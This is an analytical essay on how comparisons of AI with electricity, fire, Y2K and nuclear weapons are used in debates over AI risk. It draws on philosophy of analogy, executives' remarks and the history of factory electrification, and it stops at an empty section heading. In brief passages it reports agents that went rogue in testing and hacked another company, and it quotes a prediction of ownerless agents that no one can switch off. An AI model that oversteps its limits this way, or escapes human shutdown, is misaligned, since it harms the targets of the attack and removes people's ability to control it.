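# Electricity, fire, the printing press and Y2K as comparisons for AI risk

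## How a comparison with an older technology carries a conclusion about AI

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence often draw comparisons with something older. Those who think the fears are exaggerated tend to bring up electricity, fire or the printing press, which all did harm but which few people would now give up. They also cite the Y2K bug, a flaw in how computers stored dates that was expected to cause chaos on January 1, 2000, but caused little, and earlier public alarms over new media. People who take the fears seriously are more likely to mention nuclear weapons and pandemics.

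Much of the debate is about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. No such event has happened, so neither side can cite a precedent. Both sides instead compare AI to an older technology, and the comparison usually implies a policy.

### The parts of an analogy

People use analogies to explain or predict a less familiar case (the target) from a familiar one (the source). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the general form of the argument: the source and the target are alike in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or something close to it. The similarities can give the conclusion some support but can't make it certain.

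One of the encyclopedia's examples involves electricity. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the colour of the light, the crooked path and the power to melt metal. Pointed metal also attracted the laboratory fluid. Franklin did not know whether it attracted lightning too, but he thought it probable given the twelve shared properties, and added, "Let the experiment be made." In this analogy, the laboratory fluid is the source, lightning is the target, the twelve properties are the matched features, and attraction to pointed metal is the conclusion carried over.

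People easily carry a conclusion from one case to another, which is part of the trouble. In the encyclopedia article *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) explains that people line up the relations in two cases and then fill gaps in one (the target) with whatever completes the pattern in the other (the source). Those inferences still need checking, at least against what is already known about the target. The case that comes to mind is also not always the most instructive one. Gentner reports an experiment in which people had to make a persuasive argument about a situation that paralleled the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent of them used the film, compared with 30 percent when only the underlying structure matched.

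### One source, opposite advice

Electricity shows how much depends on which features a speaker matches. Here is the argument for adoption:

1. AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology: one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions.
2. Societies that took up electricity grew richer for it.
3. So society should take up AI, and quickly.

And here is the argument for caution:

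1. AI, like electricity, reaches into nearly every home and workplace and can do harm there.
2. Exposed wires killed people, and electricity became tolerable to live with only as engineers, businesses and governments made rules for it.
3. So society should make rules for AI.

Both speakers have their history right, but they match different features of electricity to AI and so draw different conclusions. A listener can't tell from the phrase "AI is like electricity" which argument will follow. Executives who sell AI mostly mean something like the first, and their critics now answer with the second. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made one such remark, the South African columnist Jennie Ridyard replied that electricity comes with many regulations and safety protocols (Ridyard, 2026, *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*). The Harvard law professor Noah Feldman used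 the same history to argue that rules and growth can go together, saying that electricity is "probably the most regulated industry in U.S. history" and still innovates (Fortune, 2024).

Even people who agree on "wire it safely" disagree about the rules. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) starts from another Altman remark, that intelligence will be a utility like electricity or water, and asks which layers of the AI industry the law should regulate as public utilities. An article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, proposes an industry body to set and enforce standards, modeled on the one for the electricity grid. An article in The Spectator Australia draws nearly the opposite lesson. It notes that governments have building codes for houses and safety rules for toasters but no economy-wide electricity code, which suggests regulating the uses of AI one at a time. These proposals would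 produce very different laws, and electricity is a fair precedent for each of them.

### Three kinds of reassuring comparison

A reassuring comparison likens AI, or warnings about it, to something that society absorbed or that proved less harmful than people feared. These comparisons are about different things, so different evidence would count against each.

Comparing AI to electricity, fire or the printing press makes a claim about the technology. Whether the comparison holds depends on facts about AI itself, such as how it breaks, who can control it and how fast it spreads.

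Somebody who says that people panicked about earlier inventions too is comparing the public's alarm about AI with its alarm about those inventions. A moral panic is a wave of alarm out of proportion to the threat that set it off, and a technology panic is a moral panic about a new technology or medium. A person can make this comparison without knowing how AI works, because all the matched features belong to the alarmed people, such as their predictions of ruin or their worry about the young. Its weak point is the choice of reference class, the group of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. Someone who collects only false alarms will conclude that alarms are always false. People can also panic over things that are in fact dangerous.

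Y2K is used as a comparison for warnings about AI. The Y2K warnings came largely from engineers and officials, who could point to the faulty code and say when it would fail. The comparison suggests that technical experts, too, can lead themselves and everyone else to expect a disaster that never comes. But programmers spent years repairing systems beforehand, so Y2K is also a standard example of the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes a danger look as if it was never real.

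In conversation, people confuse the claim that society absorbed an older technology with the claim that people once denounced it. This happens most with the printing press, which serves as an example of both. Evidence that people feared the printing press does not show that it did little harm.

### The catastrophic comparisons on the other side

A catastrophic comparison likens AI to something that can kill on a vast scale. The best known is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released on May 30, 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It calls for making the prevention of human extinction by AI a global priority alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis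 Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

Read strictly, the sentence only ranks AI alongside two other dangers. The organisers went further in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It likened the mood to early discussions of atomic energy and quoted the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, who wanted the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed. Hendrycks added that pandemics had not been on the public's radar before COVID-19, and that countries had managed to cooperate against nuclear war. This is a full analogy, and its conclusion for AI is that countries should prepare early and work together.

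Altman has used both kinds of comparison. These can be consistent, because someone can expect AI to be sold like electricity and still think its worst outcome belongs in the same category as nuclear war.

Like electricity, nuclear technology can support different conclusions about AI, because governments license power plants but not private atomic bombs. In October 2026 a former safety lead at OpenAI argued for regulating AI like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning before each release of a frontier model, according to Chen (2026). A few days earlier Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, had noted that corporations may not develop new nuclear weapons or pathogens and asked why AI should be any different (Reich (2026)).

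*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. The usual objection to such works is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device while AI is a general-purpose technology, which is also the main argument for comparing AI to electricity instead. Critics add that software is harder to detect than uranium and that private companies, not states, lead the work. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks critics make too much of them, because an analogy can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, make ambitious proposals discussable, and warn of ways they might fail. For example, the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, failed, according to one account in the review, because the Soviet Union saw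 it as a way to lock in American dominance. A plan for AI that froze one country's lead could meet the same objection. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison as a source of policy ideas, but it does not make the comparison evidence that AI could kill everyone.

### Maas's catalogue

Electricity and nuclear weapons are two of the 55 analogies for AI that the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 literature review from the Institute for Law & AI. Maas sorted them under five headings: what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an optimization process, a "stochastic parrot"), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what it is for, and what its side effects are. For each analogy, he noted what it brings to policymakers' attention.

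Maas's catalogue lists "the new electricity / fire" under function, as a "generally enabling technology", next to the internal combustion engine. Maas attaches economic policy questions to it, about use across many sectors, increasing returns to scale, the value of capital relative to labour, and inequality. The entry omits accidents, although both electricity and fire kill people. This fits how promoters use the comparison, and Ridyard and Feldman address this gap. Nuclear weapons are also listed under function, as a "critical strategic asset" that raises questions about arms races and proliferation. Catastrophic and existential risk has a separate entry under side effects, where the policy questions include whether to pause the development of advanced AI. The catalogue leaves out past panics and Y2K because it covers comparisons for AI, not for people's warnings about AI.

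Maas also describes five stages at which metaphors can shape what a society does with a technology.

- **Invention.** In the early 2000s, by one account, the idea of the electric car as a "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers and investors interested through a slump.
- **Research.** The words for a technology affect which academic fields study its effects, and with what methods.
- **The political agenda.** Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines dwelt on the injuries and got their bans. The same approach has worked less well against "killer robots".
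- **Policymaking.** If officials think of AI as a product, product safety law looks like the obvious tool, though it does not address risks that arise while a company is still developing a system.
- **Legislation and the courts.** In copyright suits over image generators, the plaintiffs called the programs collage tools. Others preferred to picture an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting.

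Most of the support for these stages comes from case histories, where it is hard to separate the effect of a word from the interests of the people who chose it. The US military called the internet "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, and later got a Cyber Command, but it might have wanted one anyway. Maas needs evidence of a framing effect, a change in opinion caused by which aspects of a subject a message stresses. The 2011 experiment that the review cites found a modest one. People who read about crime as a "virus" favoured law-and-order measures less than people who read about it as a "beast", but a majority of both groups favoured them. There is less evidence about the comparisons in the AI safety debate. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of studies mostly from 2025, found no academic analysis devoted to the metaphors of AI safety and security.

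### Testing a comparison

Maas writes that a metaphor cannot really be "wrong", only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right for metaphors used as descriptions but is too lenient for metaphors used as arguments, because an argument can fail to support its conclusion at all.

Counting the similarities between an older technology and AI does not show whether the comparison supports a conclusion about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes, which might suggest life on Mars. Mars today is freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But ancient Mars is more likely to have had life, because cold is hostile to life. The extra similarity therefore weakens the argument for life on Mars today.

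Philosophers have proposed better tests. Mary Hesse required that the features the two cases share be causally linked to the result in the old case. Paul Bartha accepted any clear connection, but added that the new case must not differ from the old one at a point on which that connection depends. Roughly, a comparison supports its conclusion only if the shared features produced the result in the old case and could do so again in the new one.

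The adoption argument does fairly well on this test. A technology that enters every industry can raise output in each of them, so generality is a plausible cause of the gains from electricity. AI is general too, but that doesn't establish how soon the gains will come.

The same comparison does not support the conclusion that AI poses no risk of catastrophe, because generality is not what made electricity safe. Education, regulation and safety measures by business helped, as Fortune noted, and so did the nature of electric current. A bad wire endangers the people near it, engineers understood the physics well enough to prevent most faults, and a current has no goals. These features kept the harm from electricity local. AI differs in these respects. Researchers still understand the inner workings of large neural networks poorly, and companies now build AI systems as agents that plan and act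 over many steps.

Comparing AI to nuclear technology to argue that it could cause human extinction has the same problem. Nuclear bombs can destroy cities because of the energy that a chain reaction releases, and AI has no counterpart to that. The two technologies do share other features, including civilian and military uses and rivalry between great powers. Those similarities support conclusions about arms races and treaties, but not about extinction.

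How much a comparison has to prove also depends on what the speaker uses it for. The encyclopedia separates arguments that make a conclusion probable from arguments that only make it worth investigating, which need much less support. Franklin needed only the second kind, because his next step was an experiment. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so people have to act on the comparison and whatever other evidence they have. A person who infers from electricity that AI needs no special precautions therefore needs a stronger analogy than a person who infers from the bomb that somebody should look into the danger. The signatories of 2023 went beyond calling for investigation and asked for a global priority, and a resemblance to nuclear war gives that request little support without a separate argument about what AI systems can do.

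## AI executives on fire and electricity

Most of the executives who compare AI to electricity run companies that sell AI, and they have used the comparison for different purposes over the past decade. Andrew Ng used it in 2017 to tell business people how many industries AI would change. A year later Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, added fire, partly as a warning. By September 2026 Sam Altman was telling governments that rejecting AI would be like rejecting electricity a century ago.

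### Andrew Ng's "new electricity"

Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of the online course company Coursera, gave the best-known early version of the electricity comparison in a talk at Stanford. Synced's *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017) dates the talk to January 25, 2017, when Ng was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. insideHPC's *Andrew Ng on why Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017) quotes him as saying, "We're making this analogy that AI is the new electricity." Electricity had transformed farming, transport, communications and manufacturing about a hundred years earlier, and Ng saw a clear path for AI to do the same to many industries. He expected AI to affect entertainment, retail and logistics especially.

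Ng compared AI to electricity because of its breadth. He had separate reasons for not fearing AI, which Lynch (2017) reported in an article for Stanford's business school. Ng thought AI was still "extremely limited" next to human intelligence, saw no clear path to a sentient machine and guessed that one might take hundreds or thousands of years. He said worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. This reassurance depended on how little AI could do in 2017, so an executive who compares AI to electricity today can't use it. Altman now describes OpenAI's models as superhuman in many of their capabilities.

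Ng also warned that talk of evil AI was covering up a more serious problem, the loss of jobs. He thought Silicon Valley should own up to it and governments should pay unemployed people to study. His warning fits the electricity comparison, because a technology that changes every industry will disrupt work in all of them. But it was easy to leave out. Ng soon resigned from Baidu, and in his farewell letter, reprinted by The Robot Report, the sentence with the comparison mentions only "enriching the lives of countless people."

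### Sundar Pichai adds fire

In January 2018 Pichai gave a public interview in San Francisco, hosted by the broadcaster MSNBC and the technology site Recode. He said AI was "more profound than, I dunno, electricity or fire." Kara Swisher, one of the interviewers, objected that fire was pretty good. "Well, it kills people, too," Pichai answered. He added, "We have learned to harness fire for the benefits of humanity ..." He concluded that "AI is really important, but we have to be concerned about it." These quotations come from a CNBC report that the blogger apicciano reproduced in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai*. Pichai also said in the interview that it was right to worry, because people who don't worry about a problem won't solve it.

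In the second half, Pichai went beyond ranking inventions by importance and gave a reason to take precautions. He was saying that fire had been dangerous, that people had had to work to control it, and that AI would need the same effort. The comparison is still reassuring, since everyone knows that people did learn to live with fire.

Several news reports in 2018 printed both halves of Pichai's comparison, including the deaths. A Gizmodo writer quoted the whole exchange, called the comparison absurd and arrogant, and said Pichai sounded a little ridiculous being mindful of the danger while his company built faster and smarter AI. Most of the versions that left out the deaths were later repetitions, including Pichai's own.

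He repeated the ranking that month at the World Economic Forum in Davos. There he spoke more mildly of harnessing a technology's benefits "while minimising the downsides," according to the Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018). He also asked countries to demilitarise AI and to cooperate on its risks on the scale of the Paris climate agreement.

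Two years later, Pichai returned to Davos and repeated the comparison to fire and electricity, but he also added a second one. "AI is no different from the climate," he said in an interview that Bloomberg News' *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020) covered. He meant that a few countries can't make AI safe by themselves and that the world needs a common framework. He used fire and electricity to convey how much AI matters, and the climate to argue for international rules. Electricity would have been a poor comparison for that argument, because a country can make its own wiring safe whatever its neighbours do.

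In a 2021 interview for the BBC's *Google boss Sundar Pichai warns of threats to internet freedom*, Pichai added the internet to the things he said AI would outdo. He was slightly more modest in a later conversation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calling AI "as important or more than fire and electricity," as MIT Sloan reported. He repeated the comparison on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023, and Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'*, noted that he had been making it for five years. His reason, he said in the CBS interview, was that AI gets to "the essence of what intelligence is." He also called for regulation, including laws with consequences for people who make harmful deepfakes.

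Pichai had used fire to argue for concern in 2018, but when he addressed heads of government at a summit in Paris in February 2025, he used the breadth of AI to argue for speed. In the speech, which Google published as *The AI Action Summit* (Pichai, 2025), he called AI "a truly general purpose technology" that every company and every sector would use. He acknowledged inaccurate output, deepfakes and a possible "AI divide" between those with access and those without, but he told the leaders, "The biggest risk could be missing out." He asked them to fill gaps in existing laws instead of writing entirely new ones, and to keep their rules aligned across borders. Google expected to spend about $75 billion on capital investment that year.

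A few months later, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Pichai whether AI might be the greatest productivity multiplier in history. Pichai recalled his earlier statement and stood by it, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. He said AI differs from electricity and the internet because it is progressing very fast, nobody knows its ceiling, and it is "recursively self-improving," meaning that AI can help build better AI.

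Pichai offered these differences as reasons to expect a bigger effect from AI. They are also reasons to doubt that people can learn much about controlling AI from fire and electricity. People had a very long time to get used to fire, and fire did not improve during that time. Anyone who says AI will be more profound than electricity concedes that electricity was a smaller change, and the larger the gap, the less reassuring it is that electricity turned out well.

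Pichai also has an argument for optimism that doesn't rely on fire. If p(doom), the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, became high, he said, all of humanity would want to lower it and would make more progress against it. This could well be true of a danger that most people recognise in time. His argument is less reassuring if people disagree about the danger until late, and in 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies still disagree about it.

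### Sam Altman's meter

Altman applied the electricity comparison to OpenAI's business on March 11, 2026, in a conversation with OpenAI board member Adebayo Ogunlesi at an infrastructure summit held by the investment company BlackRock. He expected OpenAI to sell intelligence much as other companies sell power and water, with customers who "buy it from us on a meter." *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes the remark and explains that AI companies charge by the token, the small unit of text or other data that a model takes in or produces. Computing power is limited, so if demand exceeds it, companies must raise their prices or turn customers away.

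Ng had compared AI and electricity by their effect on other industries. Altman was comparing how they are sold, with a supplier billing its customers. That comparison is attractive to an audience of infrastructure investors, because people seldom stop buying electricity and power stations need financing. In the same conversation, Altman said he wanted intelligence to become "too cheap to meter," a phrase he borrowed from the energy industry and admitted "didn't quite work" there. His solution to high prices was to build more computing capacity.

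Dellinger pictured someone unable to pay their intelligence bill, and suspected that the word "utility" was a hint at public money. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had earlier spoken of a federal "backstop" for the company's data centres, and Altman had said he expected the government to end up as "the insurer of last resort." Both later retreated from the idea. Altman did not ask for subsidies at the summit, so Dellinger's suspicion is only a guess. But "utility" does imply more than metered billing, because governments often decide what a power company may charge and whom it must serve. That is why Sitaraman could get from the same remark to public-utility law.

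### Electricity at the G20

On September 2, 2026, G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to discuss new technology. Altman appeared on stage with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He told the ministers that keeping AI out of a country would be "approximately as bad of an idea" as keeping electricity out had been "100 plus years ago." According to the news agency IANS's *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026), he accepted that governments could choose their own regulations and could build or rent data centres. But he said of using AI, "For sure, I think it is not negotiable," and added, "You have to use it."

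Altman predicted the greatest small-business boom in history, and mentioned a laundromat operator who used ChatGPT for marketing, contracts and dealing with suppliers. He also expected people to talk about AI much less in ten years, because they would expect it everywhere, as they now expect a socket in the wall. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Altman Says the Use of AI is 'Non-Negotiable'* repeats a remark of his from CNBC: "A kid growing up today will never be smarter than AI." The remark makes the analogy with electricity look stranger, because nobody had to compare a power station's intelligence with a person's.

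Altman again used electricity to explain the limits of OpenAI's responsibility. He said OpenAI wanted enough constraints on its systems to avoid catastrophe, but would otherwise respect each country's right to use AI in its own way, even where OpenAI disapproved. "I don't like everything that people do with electricity either," he added, according to Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders*. This likens OpenAI to a power company, which nobody blames for what customers plug in. The comparison is poor because a power company supplies the same current to a hospital and a counterfeiter and can't tell them apart. An AI company can train a model to refuse some requests and can watch how customers use the model on its own servers. Altman's constraints against catastrophe depend on that kind of control.

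Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, made a similar speech that day. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train and run AI. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms* quotes him as saying that every country would have to recognise that AI is infrastructure, "just as it's water, roads, electricity, the internet." He called being left behind "the single worst outcome." Unlike Altman, he concluded from this that governments should not regulate theoretical harms and that companies should take it upon themselves to develop AI safely. He also counted fearful talk among the dangers, since it could cause a country to fall behind.

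Huang and Altman also disagreed about data centres. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks* reports that Huang wanted every country to build its own, while Altman said that some could rent capacity abroad. Each man's recommendation suits his company, because Nvidia sells equipment for data centres and OpenAI sells access to models that run in them.

Altman's comparison is about whether a country should have AI at all, but the main dispute at the meeting was over rules. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) describes the American hosts pressing the other members to avoid new regulation. The European Union had just placed ChatGPT under stricter supervision. A minister could accept the comparison with electricity and still vote for the European rules. In their joint statement, *The Carolina Principles for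 Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ministers asked governments to adopt policies that "intentionally promote innovation." Huang's claim that the harms are theoretical would support light regulation much more directly if it were true.

### The cost of being late

The best argument for the executives' position starts with what people lose without a general-purpose technology. Pichai says his family in Chennai waited five years for a telephone. Before it came, he would make a four-hour round trip to a hospital to fetch his mother's blood test results, and sometimes the staff told him to come back the next day. With the telephone, getting the results took about five minutes. Electricity matters even more. A clinic without power can't keep vaccines cold or run an operating theatre at night, and a factory without it can't compete with one that has it. Few of these losses appear in any accident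 record, so a government that counts only the harms of a new technology will underestimate the risk of waiting.

A country that adopts a technology late also has to catch up with foreign companies that have already trained workers and set the technical standards. No official can list in advance everything that people will do with a general-purpose technology, so a rule that demands proof of benefit first would block uses that nobody has thought of yet. Pichai adds that AI can reach poor countries sooner than older technologies did. He told the Paris summit that the price of processing a million tokens had fallen from four dollars to 13 cents in 18 months. A country can rent AI services over the internet without first building the equivalent of a national grid.

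This is a good argument for giving people access to AI but a weaker one against caution. The countries that electrified late mostly lacked money or had a colonial government that did not bother, and few if any rejected electricity. They were often poor before they fell behind, so the gap between them and the early adopters overstates the harm caused by the delay. Pichai's family also waited because telephones were scarce, not because of a safety rule. His price figures even give buyers some reason to wait, since anyone who waited those 18 months paid about 3 percent of the original price.

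The argument also fails to separate the decision to use current AI from the decision to develop more powerful AI, a distinction that never arose with electricity. A government can encourage hospitals, schools and small firms to use today's models and still want limits on the development of much more powerful ones. The laundromat could keep using ChatGPT even if frontier development slowed. To use the harm from late electrification as an argument against such limits, one has to show that the next generation of models will bring benefits that existing models can't, and that these are worth the added danger. Altman and Pichai believe the new models will bring such benefits, but the history of electricity offers little evidence about whether they are worth the danger.

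### Commercial interest

All these speakers gain if listeners accept the comparison. The Insurance Journal article notes that the American position at the G20 largely matched what the biggest AI companies want, and that federal requirements could cut their profits by slowing new releases or forcing product changes. This doesn't make the comparison wrong. An executive can also profit from warning about AI, since a product that might endanger the world must be powerful, so a financial motive could explain either message. The motive is more useful for explaining why the executives talk about electricity's reach, growth and steady demand, and much less about electrocution or price controls.

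The companies also need the public's permission to build. At the G20 Altman called AI "incredible magic of intelligence in a bottle" and said that the industry would need much more infrastructure to keep it cheap. *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that protesters outside were objecting to data centres. Activists had held 142 demonstrations against data centres in July, and two-thirds of Americans opposed building one in their area. *Sam Altman says AI developers have fumbled at communicating the technology's benefits* (Constantin, 2026) reports that local opposition had blocked or delayed 75 projects worth about $130 billion in one quarter. Altman blamed the industry for explaining itself badly.

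Comparing AI to electricity is awkward now, because electricity is one of the things that the protesters are worried about. Data centres use a great deal of it, and residents fear higher bills. Early electrification brought light to the streets where the power lines went up, but a town that accepts a data centre gets no more use of the AI than anywhere else. Some places do gain locally, and their example is a better answer to a worried neighbour than the comparison with electricity. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, has used the income from them to cut its residential property tax rate every year for a decade.

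### The same leaders' warnings

Shortly before he went on stage in Chapel Hill, Altman told the news site Axios that "the next generation of models are going to be sobering for everybody." He said the models were becoming superhuman in many ways and "we are just sailing in unknown waters." He suspected that the pace of progress would from then on depend on how quickly companies could advance safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (Axios, 2026) reports that he was under scrutiny because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue during testing and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. It also reports that OpenAI was about to release Astra, the first model it had placed at its "critical" level for cyber capability.

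He gave both journalists and ministers a mix of reassurance and warning. He told Axios that everything had "gone quite well so far," and he told the ministers that "worry is warranted." On stage he also said that things would go very wrong with cybersecurity unless people acted urgently, and he mentioned biological threats and the danger of a small group controlling AI. He called OpenAI's position that of "pragmatic centrists," who want to avoid both blind optimism and doomerism. These views are compatible, and together they amount to support for wide use of AI with careful releases.

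The electricity comparison still fits poorly with the interview. A country that accepted electricity in the 1920s knew roughly what it was getting, because the current would be the same the following year. Accepting AI as "not negotiable" in 2026 also means accepting, unless the country says otherwise, models that nobody has built yet and that Altman himself expects to be sobering. If safety work must set the pace, somebody has to be able to delay a new model, and a speech about the folly of refusal makes that harder.

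Altman has alternated for years between alarming and reassuring descriptions of AI. The CNBC report on Pichai's fire remark in 2018 also mentioned that Altman had likened AI to nuclear fission. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Popular Science's *Sam Altman* recounts that at Davos the following January he said artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or outdo people at most mental work) would "change the world much less than we all think." In 2025, according to Benzinga, he compared the mood among OpenAI's researchers to that of the scientists who watched the first nuclear test and asked what they had done. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that in New Delhi in February 2026, three weeks before the BlackRock summit, he proposed an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear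 sites.

His choice of comparison depends partly on his audience. He talked about metered utilities to infrastructure investors and about the atomic bomb to podcast listeners. But he spoke at policy summits in both New Delhi and Chapel Hill, and he used a nuclear comparison at one and electricity at the other. Even if both comparisons are partly right, listeners need to know which risks he would treat like a faulty appliance and which like a reactor, and they can't learn that from either one.

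Other executives have softened their warnings about job losses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic once said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and now calls it a job multiplier, while Altman said in 2026 that a "jobs apocalypse" was unlikely. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the earlier warnings helped make AI unpopular and that mass job losses have not yet happened. Either could explain the change.

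Huang avoids the tension by calling the harms theoretical, but the break-in at Hugging Face actually happened. Some people inside OpenAI expect worse. That same week Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, published a memo about "sovereign agents," AI programs with no human owner. Axios quotes Ball's prediction that such agents will not run in any single place "that a human can pull the plug on."

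## AI as a normal technology: electricity and the slow spread of inventions

The executives at the G20 used electricity to argue that countries should hurry, but economic historians emphasize how long its benefits took to arrive. American factories could buy electric motors for decades before electricity made the factories much more productive, because their owners first had to learn how to design a factory around it. In 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based a general view of AI on this delay. They put AI in the same class as electricity, expect its effects to take decades, and think people can keep it under control without drastic measures.

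### General-purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the theory its standard form in a 1995 article, *General Purpose Technologies*. Their three criteria are wide use, continuing improvement and what they called innovational complementarities. The third means that each improvement in the technology gives users more reason to invent things of their own, and those inventions raise demand for further improvement. For example, a better electric motor makes it worth designing a new machine tool, and sales of the tool help pay for better motors.

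The third criterion helps explain why such technologies spread slowly even though they are important. Much of the benefit depends on inventions users still have to make. A motor maker doesn't collect most of the profit from a better sewing machine, and a sewing machine maker can't be sure that better motors are coming, so both have a reason to hold back investment.

AI has a good claim to meet all three criteria, but none of them concerns danger.

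### Why factories gained little at first

In 1990, economists were puzzled that productivity was growing so slowly even though companies had bought so many computers. The economic historian Paul David answered them in a short paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. A longer version, *Computer and Dynamo*, treats the computer and the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current, as "general purpose engines" that take a long time to change an economy.

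Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have seen little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to the History News Network's retelling of David's argument. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only about 3 percent of homes had electric light. Both figures took roughly another two decades to reach 50 percent. David, writing in 1990, pointed out that the first microprocessor was then about as old as the first power stations had been in 1900.

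In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Power was hard to carry far this way, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine and arranged them by their need for power instead of by the order of the work. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. This gained them almost nothing measurable, according to the summary of David in the blog post *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*.

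The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor (unit drive). Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, and managors could place the machines in the order that materials passed through them. One machine could stop for repair while the rest kept running. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change between 1880 and 1930 and finds that the saving in energy mattered less than the extra output that factories got from the same capital and labour.

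Owners had good reason to wait, because the old plants still worked and tearing one down to save on belts and shafts seldom paid. The first to switch were often putting up new buildings in growing industries. In the 1920s, productivity in American manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. In David's statistical estimate, the spread of electric motors accounted for about half of the acceleration.

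That leaves the other half to different causes, and electrification is only one case. David later published further evidence against sceptics who thought electricity and computers had little in common. American productivity growth also supported his view when it picked up in the second half of the 1990s, although it slowed again about ten years later. It is less certain what carries over to AI. Companies don't have to demolish a building to use a chatbot, so one of the main causes of the delay in David's account is weak or absent. But they do have to change who does what, whom they train and how they check the work, and this kind of reorganisation was the other main cause.

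### The arithmetic of slow adoption

A useful technology can go almost unnoticed in national statistics. Suppose that everyone who uses it becomes 30 percent more productive and nobody else changes. When users make up 5 percent of the economy, the total gain is 5 percent of 30 percent, or 1.5 percent. When they make up half the economy, it is 15 percent. If adoption takes 20 years to rise from 5 to 50 percent, annual growth is about 0.6 percentage points higher over that period. An economist could easily miss that among all the other reasons for growth to rise or fall, even though users would notice a large change in their own work.

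If the same rise in adoption took five years, the extra growth would be about 2.5 percent a year, which would be easy to notice. So people can agree on how useful AI is to its users and still expect very different economic effects, because they disagree about how many years adoption will take.

The example also assumes that users get the full 30 percent gain from the first day, but factories that kept their shafts did not get the full benefit of electricity. If early users gain only 3 percent until they reorganise, the total gain at 5 percent adoption is 0.15 percent.

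This sum works for benefits, which add up across users, but not necessarily for harms. If one user is enough to cause a disaster, it makes little difference whether adoption is 5 percent or 50 percent.

### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have argued that the way statisticians measure output can also hide a technology's early gains. Suppose a company with 100 employees sells $10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten employees to spend a year redesigning the work around a new technology, and sales drop to $9 million. Measured output per employee falls by 10 percent. Those ten people were producing a better way of working, but the national accounts mostly record their wages as a cost and leave out what they made.

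The next year all 100 employees use the new method and the company sells $12 million of goods. The statistics now overstate its productivity growth, because part of the increase is a return on an investment that nobody recorded. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting such hidden investment in computer hardware and software would put American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16 percent above the official level.

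Weak productivity figures in the early years of AI are therefore poor evidence either that the technology is useless or that large gains are coming. A company that spends a year on a redesign shows the same dip in productivity whether or not the redesign eventually works, and no one can tell which it will be until later.

### From a new model to a changed economy

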